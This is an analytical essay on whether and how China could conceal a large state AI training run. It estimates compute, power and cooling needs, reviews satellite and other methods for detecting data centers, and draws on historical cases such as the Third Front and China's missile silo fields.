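# How China could hide a state AI training effort, and what hiding it would cost

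## What would have to be hidden, and how visible it is

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most advanced of its time, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips working on a single job for weeks or months. The largest data centers that house these chips draw as much electricity as a small city and release nearly all of it as heat. In China the chips have many owners, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The state could in principle gather chips that would otherwise serve many companies and agencies for one training run of its own, a *pooled run*. It might also want to hide the run from foreign governments and researchers.

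As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a hidden run of this kind or a secret Chinese data center built for one, but the worry is common. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian describes how American observers who see Chinese models trailing on benchmarks still wonder whether China has a secret advantage, and she argues that anxiety leads people to overreact to selective evidence. Her warning is relevant here because one would expect a lack of evidence both if no hidden run exists and if one is being hidden successfully. The question also matters for any international limit on AI training, because if a state can hide a large data center, inspectors will check only the computing it chooses to show them.

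### Hiding a building and hiding its use

A state could conceal that a data center exists (*hiding existence*), or let observers see it but conceal who uses it and for what (*hiding purpose*). To hide existence, the state has to suppress or disguise the construction site, power supply, cooling equipment and heat. To hide purpose, it needs a believable owner and people who keep quiet.

Outsiders often do not know what a site is for, even when nobody has tried to hide it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, maps the world's large AI data centers using satellite images and public documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the group acknowledges even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses the machines, because rental deals between AI companies and data center owners are sometimes secret. The group was describing the United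 States, where permits and company filings are far easier to get than in China.

The people looking are intelligence services and researchers, such as Epoch AI, who work from public material. The services have informants, intercepted communications and hacked networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence as one of six layers of checking on which an agreement could rest. A state may be able to use it without the other side's consent, but the paper calls its effectiveness unclear. It treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six layers. Nearly every measured result about finding data centers comes from the researchers, because the services keep their methods secret. The services presumably do better, so a published detection rate is best read as the minimum a Chinese planner could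 expect to face.

### A small case and a large case

Two worked examples show the scale of what China would have to hide. The small case is 100,000 *H100-equivalents* and the large case is 1 million. An H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a standard of comparison. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) also uses a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents as its test case, and concludes that detection works best when it combines methods that cover each other's gaps.

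An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) per second. No training run gets all of that, because chips wait for data and for each other, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable working assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. So the small case yields

100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

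and the large case ten times as much, 3 × 10²⁷. The result scales in a straight line: half a year instead of three months doubles it, and a utilization of 20% halves it. The speed of 10¹⁵ is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, of which an H100 manages about twice as many per second, so a run that could do most of its work in 8 bits would come out higher.

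Frontier developers seldom publish training totals for their latest models, so the small case, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, can't be compared cleanly with any one of them. One of two other yardsticks is the set of training limits proposed for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects eight proposals for such agreements or their verification, four of which would forbid training runs above a set size: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The small case exceeds the two stricter limits by factors of 300 and 30 but stays under 10²⁷, while the large case exceeds all four.

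The two cases can also be compared with existing data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is close to the small case in size, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. That puts Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the large case is roughly the size of Colossus 2 and the small case is less than a tenth of that. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the large case will be half the record by the middle of 2027.

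A hidden run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would seriously breach a strict treaty and could produce a capable military or intelligence model. But to overtake the American frontier by brute force, the state would need something like the large case, which is much harder to hide.

### How much of China's computing a pooled run would take

No one outside China knows how many AI chips the country has, and published estimates differ by more than half. The most transparent estimate, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026), adds up the supply from every route by which Chinese users get chips. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. About 460,000 of that comes from legal purchases abroad, about 452,000 from smuggled chips, 904,000 from Chinese makers (including about 700,000 from Huawei), and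 a little over 1 million from data centers outside the country that Chinese companies use over the internet.

That last million should be excluded, because chips in Malaysia or the United States are under another government's jurisdiction, and a state that wanted secrecy would be unlikely to train on them. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. The small case would use between 5% and 6% of them, and the large case 55%. Adding up the low ends and then the high ends of Zakaria's ranges gives a stock between 1.15 and 3 million, though this method exaggerates the spread. Across that range, the large case would use between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the AI computing in the country.

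A newer estimate is higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and will have access to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an October 2026 Russian news report that relays the South China Morning Post. Remote access accounts for about 1 million of the current total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total. On these numbers, the large case would need 28% of the chips inside China today and 17% next year, while the small case would need 3% and then less than 2%. The 2027 forecast may be too high because the United States has since tightened its controls. Tencent and Alibaba are already warning of the effects, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

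Official Chinese figures offer a partial check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites 788 EFLOPS of AI capacity by June 2025, counted in 16-bit arithmetic. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100, that is 788,000 H100-equivalents. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website in which the speaker claimed 1,590,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2025, or 1.59 million H100-equivalents if this also refers to 16-bit arithmetic. This is close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips in China a few months later. It is unclear whether the official count includes smuggled chips.

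ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day, but it supports the first less than the matching totals suggest. In *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino worked backwards from what Chinese AI services need and also reached 2.8 million. But his workloads account for only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. He reaches the total by assuming that 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, and his own range for that share, 10% to 30%, gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million. His estimate of the computing that China devotes to training, about 128,000 H100-equivalents, is more useful. If he is roughly right, the small case would need nearly as many chips as all of China's openly known model training, though most of them could come from the much larger stock that serves users or stands idle.

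Counting in H100-equivalents also tends to overstate training capacity, because the unit measures peak arithmetic and ignores memory, networking and software, all of which matter for training. About 224,000 of China's H100-equivalents are Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H20 has weak arithmetic and strong memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Nobody outside China has shown that Chinese chips perform as their makers claim. Zakaria attributes 700,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei, which is seven times what the small case needs but not enough for the large case. By his count, the large case would require combining chips from several makers that use different software, which would be awkward for a single training run.

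### What Huawei's chips add to the power bill

Nearly all the power a data center uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. At that rate, the large case would need about 1.3 GW if built from H100s.

China does not have a million H100s to spare, so a pooled run would rely on Huawei's Ascend chips, which need more electricity for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site now holds 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, which is the power used by the computers themselves, excluding cooling. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, about 1.6 times the figure for the H100. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the estimate is based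 on about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Xataka also cites the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts Nvidia's current products at about 2.5 times the efficiency of Huawei's.

Epoch AI's projections imply that the newest Ascend generation would widen the gap. A further building at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950DT chips, would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. By Epoch AI's numbers, a 950DT provides about half the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100, compared with roughly three quarters for the 910C, and uses at least as much electricity as the 910C. The table applies these ratios to the two cases. Its last row is from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, a site in Hebei province that Epoch AI believes runs on Nvidia H20s.

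| Hardware | kW per H100-equivalent | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 | 130 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Ascend 910C and 910B (Horinger today) | 2.1 | 210 MW | 2.1 GW |
| Ascend 950DT (Horinger, projected) | 3.6 | 360 MW | 3.6 GW |
| Nvidia H20 (Zhangbei) | 5.3 | 530 MW | 5.3 GW |

The figures in the Ascend rows may be somewhat too high. Epoch AI reduces its chip counts at Horinger because, according to one report, only about 76% of the racks in the area are full. If Epoch's power figures describe the buildings' full capacity, the true ratios would be nearer 1.6 and 2.8 kW. The 950DT row is also a projection for a building still under construction. The unit measures only arithmetic, so it leaves out any gains the 950DT may have in memory or networking. Huawei has announced a successor for training, the Ascend 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027, but no independent measurement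 of its power use exists yet.

Even with a discount, the penalty is large. On today's Ascend chips, the small case would need space, power and cooling for something like 210 MW, and the large case for about 2 GW. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia that would eventually draw power on a gigawatt scale. Those chips would equal nearly 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly wants them for answering users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. The plan depends on how many chips Huawei can make, but it shows that a project near the size of the small case is now ordinary business news in China.

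China can afford the extra electricity for an open project, where the scarce input is chips. A hidden project would also have to conceal more transformers and cooling towers for the same amount of computing. But the variation between the rows also helps concealment. Horinger and Zhangbei draw almost the same IT power, yet Epoch AI estimates that one has 81,000 H100-equivalents and the other has 32,000. The same 170 MW would power about 130,000 H100s. Even an observer who measured a site's power perfectly would therefore face a fourfold range in its possible computing capacity, unless something else revealed which chips were inside.

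### What an undisguised site shows

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is the best public guide to what analysts look for. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, whose parts are recognizable in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. The main halls are the largest buildings around, usually with flat, pale roofs. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. Substations are gray lots full of steel frames and box-shaped transformers. Backup generators appear as regular rows of thin rectangles close to the halls. Cooling towers are blocks with large circular fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with grids of small fans, and identifying them requires even sharper images.

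Cooling is the most informative of these because analysts can use it to estimate power. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and their fans, measures the fans' diameter and the floor space, and uses a model to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove. The true cooling capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on how fast the fans turn. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, a well-documented facility with a published capacity of 300 MW, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW.

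Horinger shows what this kind of work looks like on a Chinese site the size of the small case. Epoch AI dates the clearing of the land to October 2023, right after a public ceremony. By February 2025 the first hall was structurally complete. In June 2025 Epoch AI judged it to be running, partly from colored smears over the cooling towers, which appear because a satellite records different colors a moment apart and the fans move in between. In March 2026 condensed water vapor was visible above that hall's towers, while a crane still stood over a second hall. By May, parked cars and turning fans indicated that the second hall was operating, and a third followed in August. The site took 34 months to go from first earthworks to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI followed the whole process with seven high-resolution images, some company disclosures and, for the next hall, a local government notice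 about a completed inspection.

Epoch AI could not see the chips in the images, so it worked out their number from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. It also compared its power estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Without the ceremony, the company statements and the sales figures, the pictures would support only something like "a large data center, probably between 100 and 350 MW".

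The Federation's study describes several limits of identifying data centers from satellite images. Optical satellites cannot see racks or processors. The layout of the racks may be visible for a few months while the foundations are exposed, so old images are worth keeping. Cloud can block the view, and recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Designs also vary. In hot, dry countries substations are often indoors, and some Amazon data centers may show no clear cooling equipment. Huawei's largest data center, in China's Guizhou province, is a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to Taipei Times (2026). A visitor can tell what it is from a low, permanent hum. Huawei apparently didn't intend the design as a disguise, but a checklist based on flat white roofs would work poorly there.

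Overhead images are especially good at showing construction. When the Emirati company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structure of its data center in Ajman was complete, images from the same month showed that workers had not yet finished laying the foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where the local authorities had offered permits for 15. Earthworks, foundations and steel frames cover a lot of ground and take months to complete, and commercial archives keep dated images of them that anyone can search later. A finished building changes little from month to month, so a state trying to hide a data center's existence is most exposed before the first chip arrives.

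A working data center cannot avoid giving off heat, so an infrared sensor could in principle tell a running site from an idle one by its warm walls and roofs, chiller exhaust and loaded transformers. Public researchers have mostly yet to do this. The Federation's study lists thermal imagery as future research and points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026. Its 3.5-meter resolution is probably fine enough to distinguish individual buildings and some equipment. Even with better sensors, infrared would show that a building uses a lot of energy but give little indication of what the energy is for, because steelworks and power stations are hot too.

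### Where detection breaks down

All of this concerns sites that someone has already decided to look at. There is little public evidence on how easily analysts could find an unknown one. Epoch AI discovers data centers through company announcements, news, social media, third-party databases and satellite images, and only then studies them closely. Its coverage grew from an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025 to 44%, at 86 sites, in September 2026. Much of that growth comes from sites that somebody had talked about, so it doesn't show how well Epoch AI would do at finding a site that nobody mentions. Epoch AI itself warns that it may miss obscure facilities below 100 MW. The Federation's author doubts that analysts can identify even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

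The main evidence on the other side is a 2025 experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to tell whether a satellite image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its test set with a power capacity above 10 MW. It missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. At least one of these was a small university cluster.

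A perfect score above 10 MW and Epoch AI's admission that it may miss sites under 100 MW can both be true, since the classifier had images of data centers put in front of it, while Epoch AI has to know where to point. What separates the two tasks is the number of false alarms. Suppose a search covered 100,000 industrial buildings in China and the program wrongly flagged one in a hundred. The analysts would have a thousand sites to check for the sake of a handful. That is tedious for a research group and quite feasible for an intelligence service. (The numbers are only an illustration; Koopmanschap and Barten give no rate of false alarms.)

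Koopmanschap and Barten use the experiment and engineering data on cooling equipment to ask at what size detection stops working. They consider sizes from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100, with each H100-equivalent drawing roughly 1 kW.

| H100-equivalents | Site not deliberately hidden | Site actively concealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Hard to conceal, but observers cannot rule it out |
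| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Observers cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | Much harder to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 (about 100 kW) | Not feasible to detect | Not feasible to detect |

The reasoning again depends on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, an operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the installation fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Because the building statistics are American, the drop in visibility between 10,000 and 1,000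 H100-equivalents could occur at a different size in a Chinese industrial district where cooling towers are common.

Both cases would be on the visible side of that step if each were built undisguised at a single site. The small case, built from Ascend chips, would draw around twenty times the power at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. The right-hand column is less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the range of what active concealment can achieve is very uncertain, and that the 10 MW figure rests on a single piece of open research. That study shows that detection at 10 MW is possible, but more effort or better instruments might find smaller sites. It also doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an opponent who knew its method and moved the cooling towers to avoid detection.

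Their table does not cover the large case. They do give a rough ceiling for any hidden cluster, on the order of a million chips, based on the number of chips that analysts worldwide cannot trace to an owner. Under that ceiling, the large case would be barely possible. But the ceiling assumes that a hidden cluster consists of untraced chips. A pooled run would use chips with known owners, which might no longer be where people think they are.

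Other methods fill some of the gaps, but most need a suspect site first. Aircraft and drones give sharper, angled views, but China can close its airspace to them. Electricity records would help if the utility handed them over. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can work where cameras fail, including underground, if someone can place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten class them as tools for confirming a suspicion. Intercepting network traffic is less promising, because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the facility and an operator can cut the outside connection altogether. Satellites are the only physical method an outside government can use over the whole country without permission. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that covert data centers may be too hard to find, and that governments would do better to track the chips.

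## Military bases, tunnels and remote protected sites

The simplest way to keep foreigners away from a cluster is to build it on land that the armed forces already guard. A base keeps out visitors and drones, and it gives the state an excuse to refuse inspectors. Scher and Thiergart advise governments against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because that could make an agreement much harder to verify. Satellites can still photograph a base, so it mainly hides what the cluster is for. To also hide that the cluster exists, the state would have to put it under a mountain, and the site would still need entrances, electricity and a way to remove heat.

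China has moved industry into the mountains before, on an enormous scale and at a cost that historians have studied in some detail.

### The Third Front

In the early 1960s much of China's industry stood near the coast and in the northeast, within easy reach of American or Soviet bombers. Mao Zedong wanted a second industrial base far inland, called the *Third Front*, that could supply the army if the country lost the coast. *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (Meyskens 2015) quotes a 1964 order to project managers to conceal the plants and put them near mountains and inside caves. *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson 2020) gives the rule as "mountainous, dispersed and hidden", with dispersal meant to limit the damage from any single air raid.

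The program took about 40% of the national construction budget between 1964 and 1980 and employed roughly 15 million people, according to Meyskens in *The Third Front Campaign*. It produced more than 1,000 industrial projects, including a steel city at Panzhihua in Sichuan, an arms complex in the mountains around Chongqing, a truck works in Hubei and an electronics base in Guizhou. The provinces involved received about half of all investment in China during the campaign, up from 30% or less before it.

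Transport was a large part of the cost. Factories in the mountains needed railways, and the railways needed thousands of bridges and tunnels. China laid over 8,000 kilometers of new track in the west, but Meyskens found that more than half of the major lines were not running until after 1973. By then relations with the United States had improved and the fear of invasion had eased. Planners also routed main lines well away from many of the factories, which then needed extra roads and branch lines. The economist Barry Naughton reports in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024) that 2,100 workers died building the line from Chengdu to Kunming. Crews later had to rebuild many parts of it to correct design errors, and the modern line between the two cities leaves about a quarter of the original route unused.

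Some of the delay arose because managers expected war and rushed. Meyskens describes how the rush led to shoddy construction and then to years of repairs, so projects finished later and cost more. Naughton writes that many plants produced nothing, while others made tiny batches more or less by hand. The truck works, scattered over several valleys around the town of Shiyan, made very few trucks there and eventually moved to Wuhan.

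The best-known figure for the waste comes from a government review in 1984. Batson reports that the review found only 48% of projects had succeeded. According to Meyskens, the reviewers thought 48% were worth developing further, and the other 52% were eventually abandoned. If Meyskens is right, the reviewers were judging which plants had a future in a peacetime economy, and the figure doesn't show that half of them never worked.

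Naughton and Meyskens disagree about how to judge the Third Front. In *The Third Front* (1988), Naughton called the program "immensely costly" and thought it did more lasting harm to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. Meyskens accepts that it wasted a great deal, but objects to judging it by economic growth because the leadership's aim was defense. A government that believed a hidden AI model would decide its security might reason the same way and spend almost any amount. But the Third Front also did poorly by the military standard. Meyskens concludes that its railways would probably have been of limited use in a war before the mid-1970s, because so few were ready. For a training run meant to win a race, a similar delay would be more worrying than the expense.

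The program is a weaker example of concealment than it looks. Officials kept the term out of public discussion until about 1980, but newspapers had reported on individual construction projects all along without saying what connected them, and almost everyone in China had some personal experience of the effort. In 1982 Naughton pieced the program together in a Chinese university library from more than a hundred stray references. The state had hidden the overall purpose from its public and from foreign scholars, but the histories do not show that it hid the plants from American satellites. The siting rule dates from a time when the main worry was bombers.

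### Which of those costs would return

A data center would avoid most of the transport costs. A steelworks needs daily deliveries of ore and coal and has to ship out steel, whereas a training cluster takes one large delivery of equipment and produces a computer file. The servers for 100,000 H100s weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, at about 130 kg for each eight-chip machine. Cabling, pumps and transformers add several times that. The steelworks at Jiuquan in Gansu, one of the inland plants in Naughton's study, made 620,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1985 alone. The interior is also far less remote than it was. Huawei already runs very large data centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou without having had to build a railway.

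Dispersal, however, would hurt a data center more than it hurt a truck factory. Large runs normally use *synchronous training*, in which all the chips exchange results after every step before continuing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* reports that copper links between racks typically work up to about 3 meters, and optical cables in the lowest layer of the network typically reach about 50 meters, so the racks have to stand close together. A planner who followed the old rule could still build near mountains and out of sight, but scattering the halls over several valleys would slow the run.

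A secret project would also be in a hurry, so haste would probably do similar damage. It would probably also put some of the best resources in an awkward place, as the Third Front did. The Third Front got many of the country's most skilled workers and some of its most advanced machinery, which is why Naughton thinks it cost more than the counts of people and equipment suggest. A pooled run would likewise take chips and engineers from companies that are short of both, and nobody would be training or serving models on those chips while they waited for a cavern.

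The closest historical parallel is the electronics base in Guizhou. The ministry that controlled nearly all of China's scarce electronics expertise tried to build a military electronics complex in the mountains there, but ran into immense obstacles. Once Shenzhen opened as a special economic zone, some of the complex's firms set up outposts there, and many later moved from their original sites to the suburbs of Guizhou's capital. Electronics firms did better close to suppliers, customers and each other. A finished data center needs nearby firms much less than a factory does, but the people who install and debug a new cluster still depend on them.

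### Digging, power and repairs

Companies already run data centers underground. Tencent has one in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou, and the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies a former olivine mine and cools its machines with cold water from the fjord beside it. These sites show that the engineering works, but both are commercial and their owners advertise them, and Lefdal's builders did not have to dig the mine.

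Digging a new cavern produces a lot of broken rock. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100-equivalents implies 20,000 square meters of floor for the small case. If the halls are 8 meters high, and access tunnels, pumps and transformers take up about as much space again, crews would have to remove around 300,000 cubic meters of rock. Rock swells by about half when it breaks, so that makes 450,000 cubic meters of rubble, enough to cover 9 hectares to a depth of 5 meters. Hauling it away would take 30,000 truckloads of 15 cubic meters, or about 80 a day for a year, which is normal for a mine or a highway tunnel. The large case would need ten times as much excavation, and 800 trucks a day would stand out almost anywhere. These are rough numbers for H100s, and racks of Ascend chips would probably need more room.

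Reusing old mines, shelters and Third Front caverns would avoid much of the digging. China has plenty of underground space. In 1965 Mao called on Beijing and other big cities to build gigantic air raid shelters with room for factories. However, a hall designed for machine tools would lack the power and cooling for 100,000 chips. Crews would have to add both, and these are the hardest parts of a data center to keep underground.

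The small case needs between 130 and 360 MW depending on the chips, which normally means a high-voltage line and a large substation. A base could instead generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors each produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, and they think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over many sites, though not easily. One or two such reactors might power the small case. The large case would need ten or more, and a power station of that size would be harder to hide than the data center.

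Outside communications matter less. A training run at a single site could go ahead without a fiber link, though one would be convenient for engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen. The training data for a large language model fits on a few racks of disks, and the finished model fits on a handful of disks, so trucks could carry both.

People would have to come and go, however, because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Software can handle many of these interruptions without a technician by restarting the job on spare machines, but somebody still has to replace failed parts, reseat loose connectors and clean optical fibers. That work would be about as easy in a tunnel as in any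 other data center, provided the site had housing, spare parts and a steady stream of staff with security clearances.

### Getting the heat out

A mountain would absorb little of the heat from computers inside it, because rock conducts heat far too slowly. If the walls of the small case's halls were 20°C cooler than the air inside, they would absorb only around 1% of the heat over a three-month run. The rest has to leave in air or water.

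Air cooling would require very large openings. To remove 130 MW with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to move about 7,200 cubic meters every second. With air moving at 10 meters per second, this would take nine exhaust shafts, each 10 meters across, and another nine to bring in fresh air. A tunnel operator would almost certainly prefer water cooling.

It takes about 4.2 million joules to warm a cubic meter of water by 1°C. If the site takes in river water and returns it 10°C warmer, the small case needs

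130 million watts ÷ (4.2 million × 10) ≈ 3.1 cubic meters per second.

Evaporation removes much more heat from each liter, about 2.4 million joules per kilogram. The small case would then evaporate 54 kg of water per second, or about 4,700 cubic meters a day, which is what 31,000 people would use at 150 liters each. Real cooling towers need somewhat more, because operators regularly drain some water to stop minerals from building up. With Huawei's chips, all these figures rise along with the power:

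| Hardware | Small case: river water warmed by 10°C | Small case: water evaporated | Large case: river water warmed by 10°C | Large case: water evaporated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.1 m³/s | 4,700 m³/day | 31 m³/s | 47,000 m³/day |
| Ascend 910C and 910B | 5.0 m³/s | 7,600 m³/day | 50 m³/s | 76,000 m³/day |
| Ascend 950DT (projected) | 8.6 m³/s | 13,000 m³/day | 86 m³/s | 130,000 m³/day |

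An on-site reactor would triple the site's need for cooling water, because nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity. A reactor supplying 130 MW would release another 260 MW as waste heat.

The need for water would rule out many sites that look ideal on a map. The dry northwest has empty land and large military areas but few big rivers. Naughton mentions a Third Front bearing factory, 80 kilometers from the city of Tianshui, that had to truck in drinking water because the local water turned out to be contaminated. Trucks could not supply a large cooling system for long. The southwest has rivers, steep valleys and frequent cloud, so it suits a buried site better.

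Both ways of using water leave detectable signs. Evaporative towers have to stand in the open air or connect to it, and their vapor is visible on cold days, as it was at Horinger. A river outfall is less obvious, especially on a large river. The underwater paper uses 0.3°C as the largest change in sea-surface temperature that natural variation would hide. To stay within that limit once the warm water had fully mixed, a river would need a flow of about 100 cubic meters per second for the small case and 1,000 for the large one. The temperature difference would be much larger near the outfall, but thermal images from Landsat-8, a standard public satellite, have a resolution of 100 meters, so a warm streak along the bank of a mountain river could easily fit within a single pixel and go undetected.

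In the small case, the site could probably get rid of its heat discreetly beside a good-sized river. In the large case, it would need a major river, and those in China tend to have towns, dams and water-monitoring stations along them.

### How the covers gave away the silo fields

Chinese military builders have hidden their work from above for decades. American photo analysts in the 1970s and 1980s recorded large rectangular covers and camouflage nets over missile silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021). The more recent use of such covers is the best public test of how well they hide construction from commercial satellites.

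In 2021 researchers found what appeared to be three vast fields of missile silos under construction near Yumen, Hami and Ordos in north-central China. The builders usually cleared the ground and put up a shelter before starting the main excavation. Most of the shelters were inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts, each covering more than 4,000 square meters. The shelters hid most details of the digging, but they also led analysts to the three fields, because analysts had already seen shelters at a known missile training area near Jilantai. The domes at Yumen and Hami were identical to those at Jilantai, which linked the two new sites to the known one.

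Some of the covers also went up after digging had begun, and all of them were temporary. Images from August 2019 show one of the first Jilantai silos a month before its shelter went up, with a hole 6 meters wide inside a shallower one of 14 to 15 meters. When crews removed the shelters after several months, analysts could see hatches, access roads and ground markings that might indicate buried cables. Radar also helped a little. A Capella Space satellite, which uses microwaves instead of light, recorded the outlines of structures under one of the domes at Yumen.

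Much of the supporting work was left uncovered. Near Hami, images showed a complex in the mountains with what looked like four tunnels under construction and large piles of excavated soil beside them. The analysts could not tell what the tunnels were for. They suggested missile or warhead storage but stressed that they had no evidence for it. They also saw construction camps, pits where builders had dug out soil, and long lines of what might be power lines. A buried data center would need most of the same things, and outsiders would probably learn about as much from images of it. They could see that someone was digging into a mountain on a large scale but would learn very little about the purpose.

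There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this case. The shelters had an ordinary use, because winter temperatures near Jilantai fall below −25°C and concrete can crack if it freezes while setting. China may not have cared much about hiding the silo fields, since a nuclear deterrent works better when the enemy knows about it. About 300 suspected silos with the same kind of shelter, spaced at regular intervals, also make a pattern that a single cavern would not. Even such a pattern can be misread, as when a suspicious grid seen at low resolution turned out to be wind turbines. The Federation of American Scientists warned that there might be relevant sites nobody had spotted.

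The lesson about timing still applies. Builders can cover a hole, but they cannot easily cover the roads, camps, rubble and power lines that appear before the site can operate. Analysts who became suspicious of a finished silo in 2021 could check archived images of the same patch of desert from two years earlier.

### The military complex in southwest Beijing

A large military compound under construction in southwest Beijing is the only real place that has been publicly suggested as a possible hiding place for a Chinese AI project. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, makes the case in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most mental work.) He relies on Financial Times reporting that the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of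 underground construction. He argues that the site's stated purpose explains the heavy security and would let the government deny any other use. The site has room to expand, including onto a nearby golf course, and an adjacent lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Since training works best on one large campus, a state would want a site of this size.

Webster also says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, though he calls his own check for them preliminary and non-specialist. He thinks the complex is probably at least a hardened command center.

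The underground part of the argument is plausible. The government has been digging in western Beijing for a long time. Meyskens found 1965 plans for the first subway line in the city's archives. They included a passage from government headquarters and an extension into the mountains to the west, so that leaders could escape in wartime. But a command center also has good reason to be underground, so signs of tunneling do not favor either explanation.

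The size of the site is even weaker evidence of a data center. Webster compares it with Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, giving the campus's area as about 92 acres. That is 4 million square feet, which matches the floor area Meta announced for its buildings, not the area of the land. Even if the site is large enough for a data center, that doesn't show it has one, because many military bases in China would be large enough.

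The lake is the weakest part. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* includes a calculation for 150 MW of heat entering calm fresh water, where only a slow, wind-driven current carries it away. The water warms by about 0.7°C if the heat mixes through a depth of 35 meters, and by about 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix. The paper concludes that lakes and sheltered inlets are poor places to hide a heat source. It assumes the machines are on the lake bed, but pumping warm water in from the shore would not hide the heat any better. The heat would be easier to detect in a small lake beside the complex than in a river, because it would build up in the lake.

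A cluster would also need enough power. Webster has in mind something closer to the large case, which would require bringing more than a gigawatt to the edge of the capital. A command center needs generators and cooling too, so a modest installation would not be evidence of a cluster, but new substations on that scale would be hard to explain. Foreign intelligence services would also watch a wartime command center for China's leaders as closely as anything in the country, which makes it a strange place to hide a cluster.

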